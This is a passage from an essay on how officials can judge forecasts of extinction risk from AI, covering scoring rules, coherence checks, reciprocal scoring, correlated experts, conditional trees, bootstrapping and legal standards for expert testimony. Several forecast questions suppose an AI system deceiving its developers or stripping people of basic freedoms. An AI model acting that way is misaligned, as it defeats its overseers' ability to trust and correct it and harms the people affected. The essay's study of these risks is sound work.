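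The variation in scores due to luck is much larger than the gap between F and G. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a forecaster's score on one question at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For that to be small compared with the gap, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million, or 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion. They leave out the constants, which would raise these figures to one or two billion and a few trillion, so their estimates, if anything, favor F.

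But they assume that F and G "forecast two different sets of events". Most of the luck then lies in which questions each one gets and how those turn out. If F and G answer the same questions, this luck cancels, because on 99 questions in a hundred their scores are identical. Only the difference between their scores matters. With the logarithmic score, that difference has a mean of about 0.000025 per question and, as it happens, a variance of about 0.000025 as well. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

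N ≈ 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score gives about 80,000 questions. If every question has a true probability below 1%, both figures fall by a factor of a hundred, to about 1,100 and 800. These figures use the bell curve, which isn't quite accurate when a few rare events decide the result, and an exact calculation raises them by around 30%. So about 100,000 ordinary questions would be enough, or about 1,000 unlikely ones.

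The unlikely questions are the ones to which G answers 1%, so they can be found without knowing the true probabilities. Someone could collect a thousand of them and count how many of the events happen. If G were calibrated, about ten would happen, but about five will.

A and B are even easier to tell apart. If both answer 300 independent questions, with A saying 1% on each and B saying one in a million, and B is right, almost certainly none of the events will happen. That outcome would have only a 5% chance if A were right (0.99³⁰⁰). Telling the tournament's two medians apart would take even fewer questions. If one forecaster says 3% and another says 0.38% on each of 100 independent questions, the chance that none of the events happens is about 5% on the higher figure and 68% on the lower.

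This makes it possible in principle to test people for exaggerated small probabilities, but doing so would be difficult in practice. One participant in the tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. At that rate, a thousand questions would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. AI forecasting systems could answer that many quickly. The questions would also have to be fairly independent, which a thousand questions about coups, defaults and border clashes in the same year would not be.

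A short list can mislead in the opposite direction. In the discussion of extreme probabilities, one participant argued that ignoring rare disasters improves a forecaster's score for as long as none has happened. If 20 unrelated disasters each have a true probability of 1%, there is an 82% chance that none happens (0.99²⁰), and then a forecaster who gave each one 0.1% will outscore one who gave the correct 1%. The opposing participant replied that if this effect were strong, practised forecasters would be worse at long-range questions than people with no practice, which seemed implausible, but agreed that it was a reason to defer to superforecasters slightly less. The worry applies to superforecasters in particular because they earned their title on lists with few disasters.

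Narayanan and Kapoor think that scoring pushes forecasters the other way. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens suffers an infinite penalty, so they say that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But the score rewards her for reporting the average of her range, not the top. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%. That is well above the geometric midpoint of 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because 0.5% is her credence.

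A thousand scored forecasts wouldn't show whether 1% is too high for AI extinction. They could show that a forecaster tends to overestimate the chance of events such as coups and bank failures, but whether to lower her AI estimate depends on why she does so. She may follow the news too closely, which gives little reason to expect the same error about AI, but if she overestimates everything that frightens her, her AI estimate should come down too. The cause must be known before the correction is applied to AI, and it cannot be determined from the scores alone.

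## Evidence of reliability that does not wait for the outcome

Forecasters' track records do not settle whose estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI to trust, so researchers have looked for tests they can apply to forecasters' answers now. Several of these tests can show that a forecaster is unreliable, but it is much harder to confirm that one is reliable.

### Numbers that fit together

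The easiest test is whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives 10% to extinction and 8% to "extinction or a comparable disaster" fails it, and we can see that she could do better without waiting for the outcome. If she had given 9% to both, her total penalty under the Brier score would be lower whatever happened: 0.0162 instead of 0.0164 if there were no disaster, 1.6562 instead of 1.6564 if there were extinction, and 0.836 instead of 0.856 if there were a disaster short of extinction. Beddor uses a general version of this result to show that a set of credences that breaks the rules can never have the highest possible reliability score.

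The improvement is usually tiny, though, and an incoherent forecaster can still score very well. Beddor's example is Ina, who is certain of something true in every relevant world but also gives 10% to its being false. Her first credence is perfect, and her second scores 0.99 out of 1. Coherence also doesn't make Ira accurate, because his certainty that the moon is made of green cheese fits perfectly with the rest of his opinions.

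McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built a coherence check into a survey of superforecasters and AI experts. Respondents estimated the probability of a warning event, the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the probability of that extinction if the event happened. Someone who gives the event a 10% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if the event happens, has to put the overall probability of extinction at 0.5% or more. The survey asked people whose answers broke this rule to revise them.

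A group's average estimates can be inconsistent even if each member's estimates are consistent. For one event, the superforecasters' average probability was 16%, and on average they said it would multiply their extinction estimates by 13.4. Those two figures are inconsistent, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply an estimate by at most 6.25 (1/0.16). One forecaster had given the event a 0.5% chance and a hundredfold effect, which is consistent but raises the average multiplier. An official who combined these averages into one forecast would get an inconsistent result.

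Stability is a similar test. If an estimate changes when only the wording does, as the public's did when a survey asked for odds instead of percentages, it can't be tracking the danger closely. Changes over time are harder to interpret. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters in the *Conditional Trees* study roughly quadrupled their extinction estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the rest did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues think events in those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the changes. Responding to new events would be to the forecasters' credit, but a change caused by the exercise suggests that their earlier estimates had not taken account of things they already knew. A steady number doesn't prove much either, since a stubborn person or one who remembers her last answer will also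 give the same number twice.

Suppose an official is 30% confident that a forecaster is reliable, and thinks that 95% of reliable forecasters and 80% of unreliable ones would pass a coherence test. A pass should raise the official's confidence only to about 34%, while a failure should lower it to about 10%. A harder test would separate the two kinds of forecaster better, but a careful person with no insight into AI could learn to pass it too.

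### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to reward effort on questions that nobody can score. They recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two groups that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The idea is that if she expects the others to work hard and honestly, her best way to predict their median is to work out the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the stable Schelling point, meaning the answer people settle on because they expect others to settle on it.

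Other answers could also be stable. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they all give the same answer, none gains by changing it. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know someone does, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number. The last assumption looks doubtful for AI catastrophe, because months of paid argument left experts and superforecasters nearly as far apart as before.

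In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by asking 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. Their forecasts could then be checked against the outcomes. Some people could win a bonus for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. So reciprocal scoring gets people to try about as hard as ordinary scoring does, at least on questions where effort helps, such as the price of oil, since anyone can look up last month's price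 and it is a good guide to this month's.

They then asked two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to a three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters thought was the best single policy, though their version was stricter than most American ones.

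The forecasters did worse at predicting how many people would die. In August 2020 their pooled median for that year was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their forecast. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' agreement about policies did not reveal that the forecasters were underestimating the epidemic.

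This fits the main objection to the method, that it rewards shared mistakes. The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average and that their errors are independent. A forecaster in the model cares about both the truth and the prize, so her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. If everyone's information is right on average, the two are equal. But suppose she thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 2% and expects the others, who have all read the same alarming books, to say 10%. If the prize matters to her three times as much as the truth, her best answer is 8% (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%), so the method rewards her for repeating most of an error she had spotted.

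In practice, forecasters may not be so calculating. After the Covid exercise, 12 of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters of AI extinction can now match each other more easily, by copying the published medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also used reciprocal scoring. They also doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to find.

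A forecaster who can't predict what other well-informed people think has probably not understood their arguments, so a low reciprocal score is some evidence against her. But she might also have scored low because she refused to go along with a mistake, and a high score shows only that she knows what the others think.

In the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each member of a single group answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of a group of researchers put the risk above 10%, but on average the group expected only 25% to do so. Those who gave this answer score the logarithm of 40/25, about 0.47, and the others score the logarithm of 60/75, about −0.22. The method also rewards predicting the shares well. This scoring encourages honesty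 because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each person should expect the group to underestimate how many share her real opinion.

The main worry about catastrophe forecasters, however, is that they can be sincere and still badly wrong. Prelec and colleagues later looked for true answers by finding those that were more common than people predicted. When researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted. The method works here because an informed minority knows that the majority is mistaken and why. With AI catastrophe, an answer could be more common than predicted simply because worried researchers had kept quiet and their colleagues didn't know how many of them there were.

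### How many judges there really are

If a hundred people who had never met, and who had studied different evidence, all put the risk of AI catastrophe near 10%, that would be impressive. It would be much less so if they had all read the same book. To put this in numbers, suppose that every judge's error is equally large on average and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. Then the average of n judges is only as accurate as the average of

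n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent ones. With r = 0.1, a hundred judges are worth about nine. With r = 0.5 they are worth about two, and no number of extra judges would ever be worth more than two.

Nobody knows r for AI forecasters, but there are reasons to think it is high within groups. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through recommendations from funders and through their own contacts. Of the 21 experts they interviewed, 13 put the probability of extinction by 2100 above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 3%. They did not mean the group to be representative, and it would be a mistake to count the 13 high estimates as independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that in the AI safety community a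 high estimate has become a way of showing commitment. They see no reason to expect averaging to remove a bias that most forecasters share.

Sceptics may share one too. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they would worry more if they read the arguments, or perhaps only people who are already worried read them, in which case agreement among the well-read partly reflects who chose to read. The correlation can't distinguish these explanations, but a study that assigned the reading at random could.

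Disagreement is more informative. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 167, so at least one must differ from the best estimate by a factor of at least about 13 (the square root of 167), though the disagreement does not show which.

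### Events that come first

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also asked the two groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This looks like the most promising approach, because events will settle the questions. But neither group moved far towards the other during the study, and one of the best questions would be expected to close the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

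McCaslin and colleagues searched for such questions more systematically. They asked 24 people, mostly AI experts, what events by 2030, 2050 or 2070 would change their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen", with a new estimate at the end of each branch. They used the interviews to write 75 questions precise enough to resolve, then measured how much learning the answer to each would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average. This depends on how much the event would change her estimate and how likely she thinks it is, so an event that would greatly raise her estimate counts for little if she thinks it is nearly impossible.

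The best question for 2030, for both superforecasters and experts, was whether AI systems would take basic freedoms away from a substantial part of some country's population, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the people for over a year or stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Learning the answer would remove about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3% of the experts'. Most of the superforecasters' figure came from one person, who said that the event would raise the risk a hundredfold. Without that person, the figure would have been about 0.5%, and the other seven would not, on average, have changed their estimates.

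The trees' questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Questions about later events were even more informative. Learning whether anyone has built an aligned general AI by 2070 would remove about 15% of the experts' uncertainty, but an official making a decision in 2026 can't wait for the answer.

A warning event could also show whose judgement to trust. Suppose forecaster A gives a warning event a 60% chance, forecaster B gives it 10%, and it happens. A gave it six times the probability that B did, so an official who had trusted them equally on this question should now favour A by six to one. If it doesn't happen, the official should favour B by only 2.25 to 1 (0.9/0.4).

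How much this should affect the official's view of their catastrophe estimates depends on how far skill at one question goes with skill at the other. Suppose A gives catastrophe 20% and B gives it 1%. If the better judge of the warning event is certain to be the better judge of catastrophe, the six to one carries over in full, and the official's weighted average rises from 10.5% to about 17.3%. But suppose the link is weak, so that the better judge of the warning event has only a 55% chance of being the better judge of catastrophe. Then the chance that A is the better judge of catastrophe is

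(6/7 × 0.55) + (1/7 × 0.45) ≈ 0.536

The odds in A's favour are about 1.15 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, and the average rises only to 11.2%. The event might also be direct evidence of danger, which would be a separate reason to raise the estimate. A link of 55% may be too pessimistic for someone who foresaw the event because she understands how AI systems go wrong, but that understanding covers only one part of a catastrophe estimate.

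Real forecasters are often closer together than A and B. In the *Conditional Trees* study, the experts gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a costly incident would lead developers or other experts to conclude that a leading laboratory's AI had behaved deceptively. The superforecasters gave it 32%. Such an incident would favour the experts by about two to one, but with the same weak link the odds on catastrophe would move to only 1.07 to 1.

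The experts also said that such an incident would multiply their extinction estimates by 1.1 on average, compared with 3.2 for the superforecasters. People who already expect an event have little to learn from it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking these recorded answers from 2030 to see whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. A forecaster who said an incident would triple her estimate, but found a reason to ignore it when it happened, would reveal a problem with her judgement long before any catastrophe.

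### Checking a gauge against itself

Jonathan Vogel (2000) described a driver called Roxanne, whose petrol gauge is reliable, though she has never checked whether it is. On Monday she sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was accurate that day. She does the same every day, and on Saturday infers that the gauge is reliable. In a similar example from Stewart Cohen, a father sets out to check his colour vision by looking at coloured slides. He announces that each slide is red and looks red to him, and counts this as a success.

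Epistemologists call this bootstrapping, and it is awkward for reliabilists. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, so her beliefs about the readings and the tank seem justified. Induction is reliable too, so reliabilism seems to allow her to establish that her gauge works without ever testing it. A forecaster could do the same by consulting her feelings about AI every morning, finding that the risk still seems to be 10%, and recording this as another accurate estimate.

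Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2010 that such reasoning fails because it treats its conclusions as new evidence. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come entirely from the readings, so they can't support the gauge's reliability any more strongly than the readings do. Beddor agrees and explains why by deriving the point from the rule that people should revise their credences by conditionalizing. During the week, Roxanne learns only what the gauge read. Her confidence on Saturday that the gauge is reliable should therefore equal the confidence she had beforehand that it is reliable, on the supposition that it would give those readings. If a reliable gauge and a broken one were equally likely to give them, her confidence should not change. If she drove all week and the gauge read "full" every day, she should probably trust it less, since a stuck gauge would do that.

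Reliabilists can accept this rule too, because on Beddor's measure conditionalizing from the best starting credences is the most reliable way to learn. So Roxanne falls short of the reliabilist ideal, either because her starting credences were less reliable than they could have been or because she used a less reliable way of revising them.

The solution stops Roxanne from gaining confidence illegitimately, but it leaves open how confident she may be at the start. If the gauge works in all the relevantly similar worlds, then on Beddor's theory the best credence in its reliability is 1 before she has looked at it. An internalist will find that about as objectionable as the bootstrapping. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who happened to be reliable could be justified from the start in being sure of her reliability, though nobody else would have any reason to agree.

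The official can also use Beddor's treatment to sort the tests. A result supports a forecaster's reliability only to the extent that a reliable forecaster was more likely than an unreliable one to produce it. Roxanne's daily check could never have failed, so passing it gave no support. Passing a coherence test gives a little support, because a forecaster can fail one, but these tests use only the forecaster's own answers, and Ira passes them all.

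Reciprocal scoring and agreement among judges avoid the problem only if the judges are independent. Two gauges can check each other if they have separate sensors, but gauges that share a sensor will agree even when it is broken, so a driver with a hundred of them is hardly better off than Roxanne. Two panels of superforecasters may likewise agree even when they are wrong if they have read the same reports and remember the same published medians.

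Warning events are a real check, because a forecaster can't make one happen by being sure that it will. But bootstrapping can return in the step from the event to the catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that an AI system will deceive its developers, and says this supports her 10% estimate for extinction because deception of that kind leads to extinction about one time in ten. The event confirms only her prediction about deception. Nobody has checked her estimate of one in ten, and if it came from the same feeling as the original 10%, she is again using that feeling to support itself.

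## Whether others may rely on an estimate its author cannot explain

Even if a forecaster's estimate of 10% is justified, an official who hears it needs his own justification for relying on it. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that an assertion gives a listener some reason to accept it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. But Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that this does not help a listener who hears two people contradict each other, because he starts with the same reason to believe each of them. An official who has heard 10% from one forecaster and 0.1% from another is in that position.

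### What a novice has to go on

Goldman's listener is a novice who has no opinion on the subject, or none he trusts enough to judge the experts by. He is like a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help him:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- the agreement of other experts
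- assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't check two experts' premises, but if only one of them answers every objection, he may infer that that expert knows more. Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can also seem quick and fluent. A forecaster who can't explain her number gives the official no argument to assess, directly or indirectly. She could still show that she knows the published evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Goldman counts this as expertise only in a weak sense, because someone can know a field's literature thoroughly and still be largely wrong about its main questions.

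Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Forecasts of human extinction never become checkable in this way.

That leaves agreement, credentials and interests. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds something only if she would be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If she would agree 80% of the time either way, her agreement adds nothing, even if she isn't blindly following the first. If she would agree 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% when the first is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that the first is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is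 often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's case is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, the count doesn't clearly favour either forecaster, because both sides have many qualified people.

Credentials are most useful as evidence when they connect a person to someone with a record of success. Goldman suggests that novices can verify a few experts by their results, then extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. An AI researcher's degrees and jobs connect her to people who built systems that work. They are good evidence that she understands such systems, but they don't connect her to anyone who has shown skill at judging the risk of catastrophe.

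An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, it is hard even to tell which claims serve an expert's interests. An AI company's employee who warns of extinction may be speaking against the company's interests, or may be helping it attract investment by making its products sound powerful. Goldman adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to win funding, which outsiders will find hard to detect.

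These three kinds of evidence give an official a reason not to treat the forecaster as a crank, but very little help in choosing between 10% and 0.1%.

### Cognitive islands

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only people with expertise in it can tell who else has any. Such a field has no test whose result outsiders can judge, as they can judge whether a mechanic has fixed the car, and no link to another field that has such a test. Particle physics is not an island, because although most people can't judge it directly, nuclear engineers depend on it and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely islands.

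Forecasting AI catastrophe is probably not a complete island. Outsiders can see whether forecasts of AI progress come true, and engineers who control today's systems may rely on some of the same ideas as people who estimate the risk. But no working product depends on a correct judgment of whether an uncontained failure would end in catastrophe. For that part of the estimate, the field is close to what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, where tests and links exist but are too obscure to be much use. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

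Michael Cholbi argued that expert moral advice is useless, because anyone able to recognize a moral expert doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. Someone who repeatedly finds, on reflection, that an adviser's arguments are better than his own has good reason to think she knows more than he does. An official who has read a little about AI could come to trust a forecaster in this way, but only if she gives him arguments to reflect on.

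Using one's own judgement to choose advisers can reinforce one's errors, though. An official who leans towards 1% will tend to find sceptics sensible, hear their reasons, and become surer of 1%, while one who leans towards 30% will do the same with worried researchers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. People who start out roughly right will improve by consulting the experts they pick, but people who start out badly wrong will get worse. One proposed remedy is to listen to everyone equally, but in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models this worked only on the assumption that more confident people are more often right, which is a poor assumption about forecasters who get no feedback.

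Nguyen also concludes that an island cannot have a public licence, meaning a way of identifying experts that all sides of a dispute accept. An official might pick out an excellent forecaster and still be unable to show citizens who disagree with him that she is excellent.

### Explaining a number to the people it restricts

A government needs something like a public licence more than a private person does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a state restricted the open release of AI models, for example, it would owe an explanation to the people and companies that lost the benefits. They do not object to companies or other private decision makers using the same forecasts.

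This is an argument about legitimacy, the state's right to impose a decision, and a reliabilist about belief can accept all of it. A judge who saw a crime may know that the defendant is guilty, but she may not convict him on evidence that only she saw. Similarly, an official may rightly believe a forecaster's 10% estimate and still have no reason to offer the people he restricts. The argument doesn't support internalism, because it concerns the reasons needed for using force, not for holding a belief.

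It also does not strictly require that the reasons be the forecaster's own. If she were well calibrated on questions similar enough to this one, a government could publish her record and citizens could check it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that track records have been invaluable in geopolitical forecasting, but doubt that skill there carries over to forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of the essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a fair question because leaving AI alone also depends on a controversial belief, that the danger is small enough to accept, and people who reasonably reject that belief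 have to live with the danger too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. Many liberals would agree, but that is a claim in political philosophy that evidence about forecasters can't settle.

### The tyre analyst and the perfume tester

US federal courts regularly have to decide whether to hear experts who can't fully explain their judgements. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), whoever calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and uses reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Expert Evidence Rule Will Be Tool to Improve Scientific Testimony*, the rule's drafters spelled out the standard of proof because many courts had been avoiding their responsibility to check.

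The leading case on skill that comes from experience is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out in 1993, the van overturned, and a passenger died. The family sued, relying on Dennis Carlson, a tyre analyst with a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years at Michelin. Carlson inspected the tyre by eye and hand for four signs of overloading or underinflation. If he found fewer than two and saw no other obvious cause, his rule was to blame a defect. The tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed all four signs to some degree, but he judged them insignificant and concluded that it was defective.

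The trial judge refused to admit this opinion, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Carlson's method depended on very small differences in wear, yet he couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. When lawyers asked how he could tell an abused tyre from one that only looked abused, he repeatedly cited the subjectiveness of his analysis. The Court asked whether his method could settle the cause of this particular blowout, so it evaluated a much narrower type of process than "expert inspection". It didn't doubt his qualifications, or that experts can often recognize abuse by inspecting a tyre. The Court also said that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so.

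But the Court didn't require every expert to describe the cues behind a judgement. It imagined a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, and suggested asking whether others in the field would accept the tester's kind of preparation. The committee responsible for Rule 702 wrote in 2000 that experience alone can be enough if the witness explains how it leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. A perfume tester could presumably do this by describing years of training with labelled samples, even without being able to put the difference between two musks into words. The explanation has to show why the skill deserves trust, which is also what an official wants to know about a forecaster.

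A forecaster who told a court that she put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% because that felt right would almost certainly do worse than the perfume tester. Her error rate is unknown, and others in her field give figures a hundred times lower. Even if they all agreed with her, that might not be enough, since the Court noted that general acceptance means little where the discipline itself is unreliable, as astrology is. But the 2000 notes let experts explain general principles without applying them to the case, so she could properly tell a jury how AI systems fail and which safeguards have worked, without giving her 10% estimate.

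In *Kumho*, the family had to prove that the tyre was defective. Once the judge excluded Carlson's testimony, the manufacturer won without a trial, though nobody had proved that the tyre was sound. It is much less clear who should bear the burden of proof when the dispute is about a future catastrophe.

### Warnings that come before good probabilities

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the burden falls mostly on those who would dismiss a warning. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore the warning. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing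 a heart attack. Price thinks the possible extinction of humanity calls for the emergency room's standard. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering", although some of the field's leading scientists had raised the concern.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and argued for hours against launching. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

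Price considers the objection that the *Challenger* engineers had well-grounded probabilities and AI forecasters don't. He replies that the difference is one of degree, since there had been no large trials of shuttle launches either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough and contested judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right, but the engineers could say which part they feared would fail and why the cold mattered, whereas a forecaster who has only a number can't tell anyone which launch to delay.

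So Price's argument works best as a case for investigating. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar argument that doesn't rely on anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He assumes that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that research and precautions are urgently needed, but leaves open which ones. One commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%. That objection looks weak now that some of the forecasters with the best records expect AI to replace top AI researchers in 2027. The commenter also objected that nobody can usefully study the safety of systems that don't exist yet. This is a reason to choose research projects carefully, and it too has become weaker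 as those systems get closer.

How much an official needs to know about the probability depends on the action he is considering. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people. If its downsides are as bad as losing 80,000 lives, it is worth taking when the risk is above 0.01%. If they are as bad as losing eight million lives, the threshold is 1%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% both justify the first precaution, so the official needn't choose between them. Only the expert's estimate justifies the second. Even an official who gave a forecaster's 10% estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise thought there was no risk, would put the risk at 0.1%, ten times the lower threshold.

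Anybody can exploit this arithmetic by naming a frightening number, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price answers that officials must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities serious people give for AI risk are far from tiny. This makes Goldman's leftover evidence more useful than it first seemed, because an official can use credentials and interests to help judge whether a warning is worth considering, even if he can't use them to determine whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%.

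Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably not object to an inquiry that restricts nobody. They disagree with Price about precautions that would be wasteful or harmful if the risk turned out to be negligible.

### Claiming less than 10%

A forecaster who can't defend "10%" might still be able to defend a weaker claim. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that officials ask for more than a probability. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one side definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls 1/6 the belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. The gap between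 belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know.

For AI catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N). Lohn applies this to a worried group that put the risk at 25% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.1%, and shows that the two could agree entirely about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe:

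| | C | N | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this invented case the groups disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups thought this way, since nobody asked them. He recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. A forecaster who can't explain her 10% may find these questions easier to answer. She might realize, for example, that most of the 10% comes from knowing of nothing that would prevent a disaster.

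The method also lets an official discount an expert he only partly trusts. If he thinks a forecaster who says 10% is 30% reliable, he multiplies her 0.1 and 0.9 by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. That gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 73%, a range that fairly reflects how little he has learned but is too wide to help him choose precautions. If he turns it back into a probability with Lohn's formula, he gets 10% again (0.03/0.30), however little he trusts her.

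Combining experts' estimates is harder still. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, their combined belief is 32% if each assigns the remainder to ignorance. If each assigns it to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange and varied results, and says that the aim is to communicate uncertainty better, not to measure risk more accurately. But almost any outcome is compatible with a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85%, so it would be very hard to show that a forecaster who reported them was wrong.

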